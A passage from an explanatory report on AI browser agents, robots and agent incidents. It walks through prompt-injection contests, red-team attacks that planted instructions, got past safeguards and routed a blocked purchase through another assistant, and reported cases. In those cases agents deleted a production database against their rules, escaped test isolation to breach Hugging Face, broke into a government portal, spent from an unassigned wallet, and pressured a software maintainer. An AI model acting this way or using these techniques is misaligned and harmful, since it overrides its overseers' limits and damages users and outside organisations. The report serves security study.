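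The ChatGPT desktop app took over most of what Atlas did. Android Authority reported that the app's built-in browser was getting multiple tabs, a password manager and autofill, and that ChatGPT's Work mode could use a separate browser in the cloud. A new side chat made ChatGPT and Codex available in Chrome. Codex began as a tool for writing software, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) now describes it as a platform for coding and other work.

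The move removed some of the old limits. Atlas's agent could not download files, but OpenAI lists downloads among the new app's features for agents. The new app also brings browsing closer to tools that run code. If one agent can both read a hostile web page and run programs on the user's computer, an injection may reach files that it could not have reached through Atlas. The risk depends on how the user has set up the app.

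A few permissions lapsed because Atlas users could not transfer their logged-in sessions. The agent lost access to any account that a user did not sign in to again elsewhere. The Chrome extension, by contrast, runs in a browser where people have often stayed logged in for years. A count of AI browsers would fall by one in August 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had probably gained access to more accounts.

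### Permissions inside Chrome, Edge and existing sessions

Google previewed auto browse on 28 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini*, 2026). It added the feature to Chrome, so existing users did not have to switch browsers, but limited the preview to paying subscribers in the United States (Google, *The new era of browsing*). Auto browse can compare hotel prices, fill in forms, and put goods in a cart without help. If the user agrees, it can also sign in to websites with saved passwords.

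Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that users may have to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service, or create an account. Chrome aims to ask for confirmation before the agent sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form, schedules an event, or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. Google warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection. Still, users who have to finish a payment themselves are more likely to notice a wrong order than those who only click "yes".

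Auto browse then spread in stages. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced it for American subscribers' phones on 18 August. It has also reached India, where subscribers could make 20 or 200 requests a day, depending on their plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic machine*.

Gemini in Chrome, the assistant that summarises pages and answers questions, spread much faster. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* reported in June that it was available in nearly every region except Europe, and attributed this to European privacy law. Counting all its users as people with a browser agent would give a number that is far too high.

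Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also operate a user's own Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Google says the agent can then access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. Someone who gave Chrome their passwords for auto browse might not expect a different agent to use the same logins.

Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude for Chrome, which *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes as an extension that works in the user's existing sessions. Anthropic began with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, blocked the extension from some kinds of site, including financial services, and had Claude ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Microsoft let Copilot take actions in Edge that October, starting with a limited preview in the United States. In August 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks on all five products.

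Refusals, usage quotas and subscription fees also limit browser agents. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested whether agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity would fill in paid surveys meant for people. Perplexity's agent completed all ten surveys with the simplest prompt, while agents in other trials sometimes refused on ethical grounds. Quotas and fees made agents a less practical way to cheat than copying answers from a chatbot. All three limits could ease without any change to an agent's formal permissions.

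### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until the companies could manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. The article also reports that Gartner criticised default settings for putting user experience ahead of security. Thurrott's *Gartner* article quotes the firm as telling security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future".

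Gartner's list of dangers mixes attacks, such as prompt injection and phishing sites that steal passwords, with accidents, such as an agent ordering the wrong office supplies at great expense. Gartner also worried that employees would misuse the browser by having it complete their compulsory security training.

The advice was reasonable for a company that had no way to restrict these agents, but it does not show how often the agents caused losses or how many companies followed it. It also became harder to apply within two months, when Google added an agent to Chrome, which many companies already used. An employer can ban Comet by blocking one program, but to keep Chrome without auto browse, it has to control a feature within the browser, and it may have to do the same for each extension or outside agent that can operate Chrome.

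Launch dates alone are therefore a poor record of what browser agents are allowed to do. An employer can remove a permission, a regulator can delay it, a website can refuse to honour it, and a developer can move it to another product with different limits. A useful count would record which actions an agent could take on a given date and for which users, and would subtract permissions when they are withdrawn.

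### What robot counts include

Most robots are not agents. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation. The typical industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed, such as welding the same joint on every car. It has no language model, so an attacker can't redirect it with hidden instructions, but one who breaks into its controller can still do harm.

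Robots driven by general models are newer. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. Shipment figures group robots by shape or purpose, so they rarely show how many run on such a model. A humanoid robot may be controlled by a language model, a pre-programmed dance routine, or a person operating it remotely.

The number of humanoid robots is uncertain. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated shipments of about 13,000, while IDC, another research firm, estimated about 18,000. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, said it had shipped more than 5,500, well above Omdia's estimate for the company. The estimates may differ partly because the firms define humanoids differently, since some have wheels instead of legs. These figures are a year old and the industry is growing fast, but they put the number of machines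 in the thousands. Many of these are in laboratories and at demonstrations.

Counts of home robots are much higher if they include vacuum cleaners. General-purpose home robots are only starting to arrive. 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025 at $20,000, with deliveries due to start in 2026. Owners can let a 1X employee operate NEO remotely for chores it hasn't learned. Delivery figures will therefore be a better count of robots in homes than order figures, but they won't measure how many work on their own. Remote control also creates a security risk, because an attacker who stole the credential for it could see inside a house and move things there.

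Robotaxis have a longer record. A safety recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles, a better guide to the fleet's size than a rounded press-release figure. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai each reported more than 1,000 vehicles during 2025. These cars use systems built for driving, so they can do far fewer things than a general-purpose agent, but a mistake can kill someone.

A combined count of Waymo and Tesla cars "in service" would also mix quite different levels of supervision. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff give guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do, but the car continues to drive itself. Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat.

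### How fast browsers and machines spread

Perplexity replaced Comet's agent for every user in two weeks. No robot maker could replace its machines that quickly. Claude's extension grew from 1,000 trial users to 6 million in about eight months, and that total is more than 300 times the higher estimate of humanoid robots shipped in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because installed extensions and robots may both sit idle, but that can't explain so large a difference.

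Companies don't always release features as fast as software allows. Google could have switched on auto browse for all Chrome users in days, but it took nearly seven months to expand from American desktops to American phones and kept the feature behind a subscription. Forecasts that assume every browser update immediately gives every user an agent will be too high, while forecasts based on the slow early stages will be too low once a company removes the restriction.

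To deploy robots, a company has to raise money for factories or vehicles, maintain the machines, and often get official approval. These steps cause delays that it can't remove by changing a setting. In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from one agency to operate without a driver and from another to charge passengers. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025.

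Once robots are in use, though, their permissions can change almost as fast as a browser's. The remedy in Waymo's December 2025 recall was a software update, so thousands of cars did not have to visit a garage. Permission can also end quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after an accident, and within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country. The number of robots in use limits how many people a faulty update can endanger at once, but it does little to slow the update.

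## Attack experiments on agents, browsers and robots

A permission helps an attacker only if they can get the agent to use it. Researchers test this by attacking agents, usually with their own accounts and harmless data. Some measure how often attacks succeed, while others look for the worst thing a hijacked agent can do. Success rates from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because few agents still use the models tested.

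### Two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Planting instructions in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for typing them to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These averages can't be simple shares of all attempts, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. They suggest that an outsider could redirect these agents more easily than users could misuse them.

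Gray Swan, a security company, later ran a contest with stricter rules. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful without giving the user any hint of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary, so the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

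Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini at least once in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Opus in 13. They didn't know which model they were attacking, which is important because Anthropic proposed the contest and staff from other developers helped with it. Models that did better on a hard science test were not reliably harder to hijack, so developers can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

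Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the contestants did. Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the filters that screen what an agent reads. However, contestants could plant only one text per attack, so they couldn't adapt it while the agent worked.

The averages also understate how often an attack works once it has succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. The 44 attacks in their sample that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with a few words changed, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

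So the 0.5% figure mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack. An attacker who finds one can expect it to work about half the time on other agents that use the same model in the same situation, at least until the developer trains the model to resist it.

### Developers' figures in 2026

Anthropic published detailed success rates with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its results on a Gray Swan benchmark, which measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

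| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the table is a better guide to the direction of change than to current rates.

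The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the test. It was 0.5% on the benchmark but much higher when attackers adjusted their text to the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that such an attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, or 2.09% with additional safeguards switched on. In a web browser, professional testers reached about 31% before safeguards, roughly 60 times the benchmark rate.

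For Opus 5, the browser attack success rate fell to zero across 129 test scenarios, a large improvement that The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of those users encounter, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also choose their targets deliberately and can work on one for longer than a tester does.

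Some of the progress comes from software around the model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, the company's improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%, and on Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, from 10.8% to 1.9%. A company that builds its own browser agent on either model without those safeguards shouldn't expect the lower rates.

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a language model to attack its own browser agent, rewarding the model for attacks that worked and letting it try each one in a simulator first. One of the model's attacks was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation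 to the chief executive.

OpenAI found the attack before a criminal did, so it could then train the Atlas agent to resist attacks of this kind. It expects to repeat this process for years. Opus 5's results came seven months after OpenAI's statement and make that statement look somewhat more pessimistic than it did at the time. They don't refute it, because OpenAI was writing about whatever attackers may invent, which no fixed set of scenarios can cover.

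### Why a low rate can still let attackers in

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that resists 99% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who tries 100 times, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

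Real attempts are not fully independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that especially strong attacks on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would give 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, and 99% after 100, which is much too high.

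A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest. An attacker would then succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100, almost exactly as reported. Other explanations could also fit these three numbers. If this one is right, an attacker gains little after the first few dozen attempts on a target and would do better to move to another.

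The same caution applies to Opus 5. At 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives 3% after 15 attempts, while Anthropic measured 2%. The formula gives 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000, but the true figures are probably lower.

An attacker can also try many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker will hijack 20 on average. This average holds even if the agents don't fail independently, but the number hijacked can then vary much more from page to page. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same text, so one page might hijack none of them and another might hijack thousands.

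### What Zenity made browser agents do

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented experiments on how much damage a hijacked browser agent could do. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Zenity found more than 20 security issues in browser agents from five companies. The researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, then had a user ask for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent mail.

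| Product | What the researchers made it do | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Steal every password in a 1Password account; take over a PC | Fixed the access to local files |
| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers on Amazon's cloud | Fixed every reported flaw |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a website that ran malware | Did not fix every reported flaw |
| Claude in Chrome | Copy an inbox; share every file in Google Drive; take over Slack and X accounts | Filed the reports as "informative" |
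| ChatGPT Atlas | Message every WhatsApp contact; order goods for the attacker; make private code public | Acknowledged the risk and strengthened protections |

Each attack used something the agent had permission to do. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a summary by Zenity's co-founder, calls the weaknesses design choices rather than vulnerabilities. Comet could open files on the computer, so a hijacked Comet could send them out. Claude could run scripts on any website, so an attacker could too. Comet still gave the user the expected answer while it sent the files away, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026).

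The attacks also differ in how far the damage could spread. An attacker can use stolen passwords to get into other accounts, and can change the master password to lock the owner out of the password manager, which the owner needs in order to respond. Although WhatsApp itself had no flaw, the WhatsApp attack could spread from one person's agent to the next because each contact received a message with a request to sign up for the same newsletter.

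Atlas could do all this despite having stricter limits than its competitors. SC Media's reporter thought only Chrome came out well, but Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened browser agent Zenity had tested. Both may be right, since Atlas had more built-in limits and Google fixed more of what Zenity reported.

Most of Atlas's limits depended on software judging whether a page or an action looked suspicious, and the researchers eventually got past all of those. One limit was different: the program would not let the agent press the final button to buy something, whatever the agent had read. After a couple of days of trying, the researchers still couldn't break it. They had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order instead, and Rufus did. (Rufus ordered a tablet but described it as an Xbox, which probably explains why SC Media reported an Xbox.)

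The damage an agent could do is hard to estimate from its own permissions alone. Atlas did not have permission to complete a purchase, but it could communicate with a system that did. The limit on Atlas would have worked if Amazon had also required the customer to confirm the order in a way no agent could imitate.

Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, and announced $125 million in new investment the same week. The account of the Atlas attack describes what finally worked after many failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Zenity had reported the attacks before the conference, to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January 2026.

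SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described both sets of findings as still unpatched in August, though some of the attacks may have stopped working by then. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and carried the protections over to its newer ChatGPT app, and Anthropic had released Opus 5. A better model may resist the original attack text while the permissions that made the attack so damaging stay the same.

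### How agents weaken the wall between websites

Academic researchers who were not selling a remedy reached a similar view of browser agents. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or controlling another. A disreputable site in one tab therefore can't read a bank account open in the next. An agent that reads every tab and types into any of them can carry information from one site to another despite this policy.

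Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They built their own websites and placed one inside another, as an advertisement sits inside a news page. They completed the attack in Atlas. When the user asked for a summary, the agent passed private content from one site to the other. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same theft if an injection succeeded, but the researchers did not complete an attack on those three.

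Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered Claude for Chrome especially risky, because it works as an extension and can run its own code inside web pages. Some agents could also read passwords that the screen shows only as dots. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and had stronger protection. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and could also do the least, according to the University of Washington. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was in the safer group, helped fund the work through gifts, but others can easily repeat the tests of what each agent can read.

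The researchers also worry about agents' memory. Some agents store summaries of what they have read that mix material from different websites. An agent might refuse a malicious instruction at first, then find it weeks later among its own notes, with no record of where it came from. The researchers showed that the conditions for this exist, but did not carry out a complete attack.

Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully to the team. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied when the study appeared. Developers are used to fixing a faulty line of code, so a report that an agent has too much access doesn't fit that process well.

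Developers' attempts to fix a vulnerability may fail. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got six browser agents to copy login credentials from a test account by first presenting the situation to them as a game. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that none of the six recognised that the theft broke their rules. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and LayerX said Anthropic's attempted fix failed.

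### Attacks that bypass the model

Attackers can sometimes control an agent without deceiving its model. A browser agent receives commands from its developer's servers through one trusted web page. In September 2026, Forever Security showed that a malicious browser extension could take over that page and send its own commands. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

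The damage again depended on what each product could reach. Through Comet, the extension could read the user's files and browsing history and control the agent. In Chrome, it could read files and switch on the camera and microphone, but not control the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension, it could control the agent but not read local files. An ordinary extension can already alter web pages, so the AI features added most to the danger by giving access to files and the camera.

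The victim has to install the malicious extension first, which makes this attack harder to start than one that begins with an email. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. US authorities rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and the Edge flaw received 4.2. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account.

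Novee Security found similar flaws in the software around Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性* (2026). The flaws in Claude Code could let an attacker run commands and steal access keys. In OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could rewrite a file of standing instructions that the agent follows in later work.

The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI could have caused the most widespread damage, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could have stolen a credential that gave access to the tool's official source code, and a malicious change there could have reached every organisation that installed the tool. All three companies fixed the flaws before Novee published them.

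A success rate for prompt injection wouldn't measure vulnerability to the Forever Security attack, because a model that refused every hidden instruction would still obey instructions it believed came from its developer.

### Robots

In one scenario in Gray Swan's contest, an agent controlled a home's devices, and contestants tried to make it operate the garage door. Experiments on robots go further, but they are smaller and older than those on browsers.

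The best-known attack experiment on robots is *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), by Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues. They attacked a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled research robot and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, each of which used a language model to turn instructions into movements. The harmful tasks included colliding with people, blocking an emergency exit and carrying a pretend bomb to a target. Their automated attack often succeeded on every task. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

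In those tests the attacker was the person giving the robot orders, so they show how an operator could misuse a robot, not how an outsider could hijack one. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested attacks by outsiders in *CHAI* (2025) by placing written instructions on signs where a machine's camera would see them. The signs misled models for driving and for landing drones, as well as a small robot car in the real world. A sign can affect every machine that passes it, much as a poisoned web page can affect every agent that reads it.

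Refusing harmful requests is harder for a robot than for a chatbot, because a command such as "drive forward two metres" can be safe or dangerous depending on whether someone is in the way. A robot maker can still limit the damage by capping the machine's speed and force in a controller that the language model can't change. This cap is similar to the purchase button in Atlas, but harder to get around, because a robot can't easily use another machine to apply more force.

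Commercial robots also have ordinary security flaws. In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. Someone nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. A year earlier, Dennis Giese and a colleague had shown that attackers could take over Ecovacs robot vacuums and watch through their cameras.

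Both of these attacks matter more as robots gain permissions, although neither involves a language model. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can spy on a family, and a hijacked humanoid could also open the door. No robot experiment is nearly as large as the browser contests, and there is no reliable success rate for attacks on the models that robots use today.

### From possible damage to real attacks

Researchers choose targets they can learn from, not the most profitable ones, as criminals do. An attacker who wants a bank password can still send an ordinary phishing email, which works on people who have no agent. Zenity needed days of skilled work to get one order from Amazon. The method would be worth a criminal's time only if it worked on many people, or if someone automated the search for new attacks, as OpenAI did.

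Experiments also leave out the victim's circumstances. A test account is logged in to the services the researcher wants to reach, but an actual user may not have WhatsApp open or have any cloud servers for an attacker to delete. Dziemian and colleagues describe their contest rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind, not a measure of how often attacks happen. The Hacker News reported that nobody had seen the extension attack used outside the researchers' tests.

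Experiments are therefore good evidence of what a permission makes possible. If a hijacked agent deleted a server in a test, agents with the same access could delete servers elsewhere, and a company can decide to remove that access without waiting for a crime. But a contest's success rate doesn't show how often real attackers will use the permission, however many people took part.

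## Reported incidents and what made them costly

Reports of real incidents show which permissions people had actually granted and whether anyone was watching, which experiments can't show. Seven cases offer enough detail to compare who or what started each one, which permission the agent or attacker used, how far the damage reached, whether anyone could undo it, and how long it went unnoticed. In five, an agent made a mistake or exceeded its authority, and nobody intended harm. Outside attackers caused the other two.

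### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

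The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided, without being asked to delete anything, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to add and remove web addresses at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and says nobody at PocketOS knew it could do more. The key gave full access to the company's Railway account.

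The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that the request would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the production database that customers were using. Railway's system accepted the key and immediately deleted the volume, along with the backups Railway stored in it, all in nine seconds.

Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so slow detection didn't add to the damage. Most of the harm came over the next day and a half. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion,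 Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

Early reports treated the data loss as at least partly permanent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data had been wiped out. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI incidents, recorded "significant data loss" in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

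Railway then recovered the database. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also described the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting damage was therefore the outage and the emergency work it forced on the rental firms, much less than the first reports suggested.

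Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the backups. If an agent with the same key sent the same request now, its owner would have two days to cancel it, far longer than the ten minutes Crane needed.

Someone other than an agent's developer or user can therefore make its actions reversible later. Railway reduced the harm that the same mistake could do to any of its customers, without changing the model or removing the agent's permission to request a deletion.

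The two companies disagree about which kinds of key Railway offered. Crane says every Railway key had full authority, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that cover one workspace or one project. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating keys didn't make the choice clear. Either way, a key created for a minor job could delete all of the business's data.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. One prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule seems to have been in place, but the confession is weak evidence of why the agent ignored it, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a new explanation that may not match the actual cause. The deletion was an accident in that the agent was trying to fix a fault, but it also exceeded the agent's authority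 because the rule forbade it.

Similar reports followed the PocketOS case. In July, several developers said GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) calls this the most severe case OpenAI has identified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. No person told the agents to attack another company, so they exceeded their authority, but the effect on Hugging Face was much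 like that of a break-in by criminals.

The agents were looking for answers to test questions they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Many of the agents kept going after they had the answer because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

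OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But it gave them access to an internal service for installing software that could reach the internet. The agents used this service to gain far more access than OpenAI had intended. They then used Hugging Face users' login credentials, which had been exposed online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

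A company can rebuild a server and replace a password, but it can't take back a copied file. Some agents also placed private test data from Hugging Face in a public dataset. Removing the dataset would stop new downloads but wouldn't recover any copies people had already made.

Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI started an investigation on 19 July, about eight days after the agents first ran code, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents overloaded the software service. It repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders of that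 response didn't know about the messages.

An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face* quotes his view that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible because OpenAI might have restricted the agents' internet access sooner, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the earlier probing was part of the July incident.

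### The Medicare portal and other OpenAI disclosures

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and had permission to use the internet. It broke in after the site refused some of its requests. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

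The damage seems to have been small. The agent read aggregate health statistics, internal file names, and some of the site's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider breach of the network.

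It took much longer for anyone to notice. The agent entered the site on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and the agency didn't know it needed fixing.

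In October OpenAI published four more cases, all from June, which brought its total to 19. In the case that drew the most alarming headlines, a model updating a cryptocurrency trading application needed to pay a fee to deploy some code. It found a wallet that its testers hadn't given it and paid from that. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as an unauthorised purchase with someone else's cryptocurrency.

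The wallet held test-network tokens, which have no value, so there was no financial loss. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обошли защиту сайтов и вывели криптовалюту с чужого кошелька* (2026), a Russian news report, states this in its text, though its headline refers simply to cryptocurrency taken from someone else's wallet. With real money, the payment would probably have been irreversible.

The model had reasoned about whether it had permission and concluded that it did, partly because the tokens were worthless, which suggests it might have left real money alone. But Forlini also quotes it reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that anyone could steal them, which would apply equally to a wallet full of real money. We can't tell from one case which reason mattered more. The payment happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

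OpenAI rated two of the other October cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In the other, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an agent looking up public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. It undid its changes but still had access afterwards, a more serious problem that an administrator would have missed by checking only whether the system was back to normal.

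Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them, although the records already existed. Reuters reports that the company's review involves about 50 petabytes of data, which is far too much for people to read. Logging therefore did little to shorten these delays until OpenAI had software to search the logs for the right behaviour.

### A government test that reached a real project

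Tests run by a government body, as well as by developers, have affected outsiders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

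The permission involved was ordinary. Anyone with internet access can open an account and propose a change to a public software project, and the maintainer decides whether to accept it. The fake accounts were an attempt to influence that decision. Code that a maintainer accepts can reach everyone who installs the next version, so the harm could have spread far beyond a single project.

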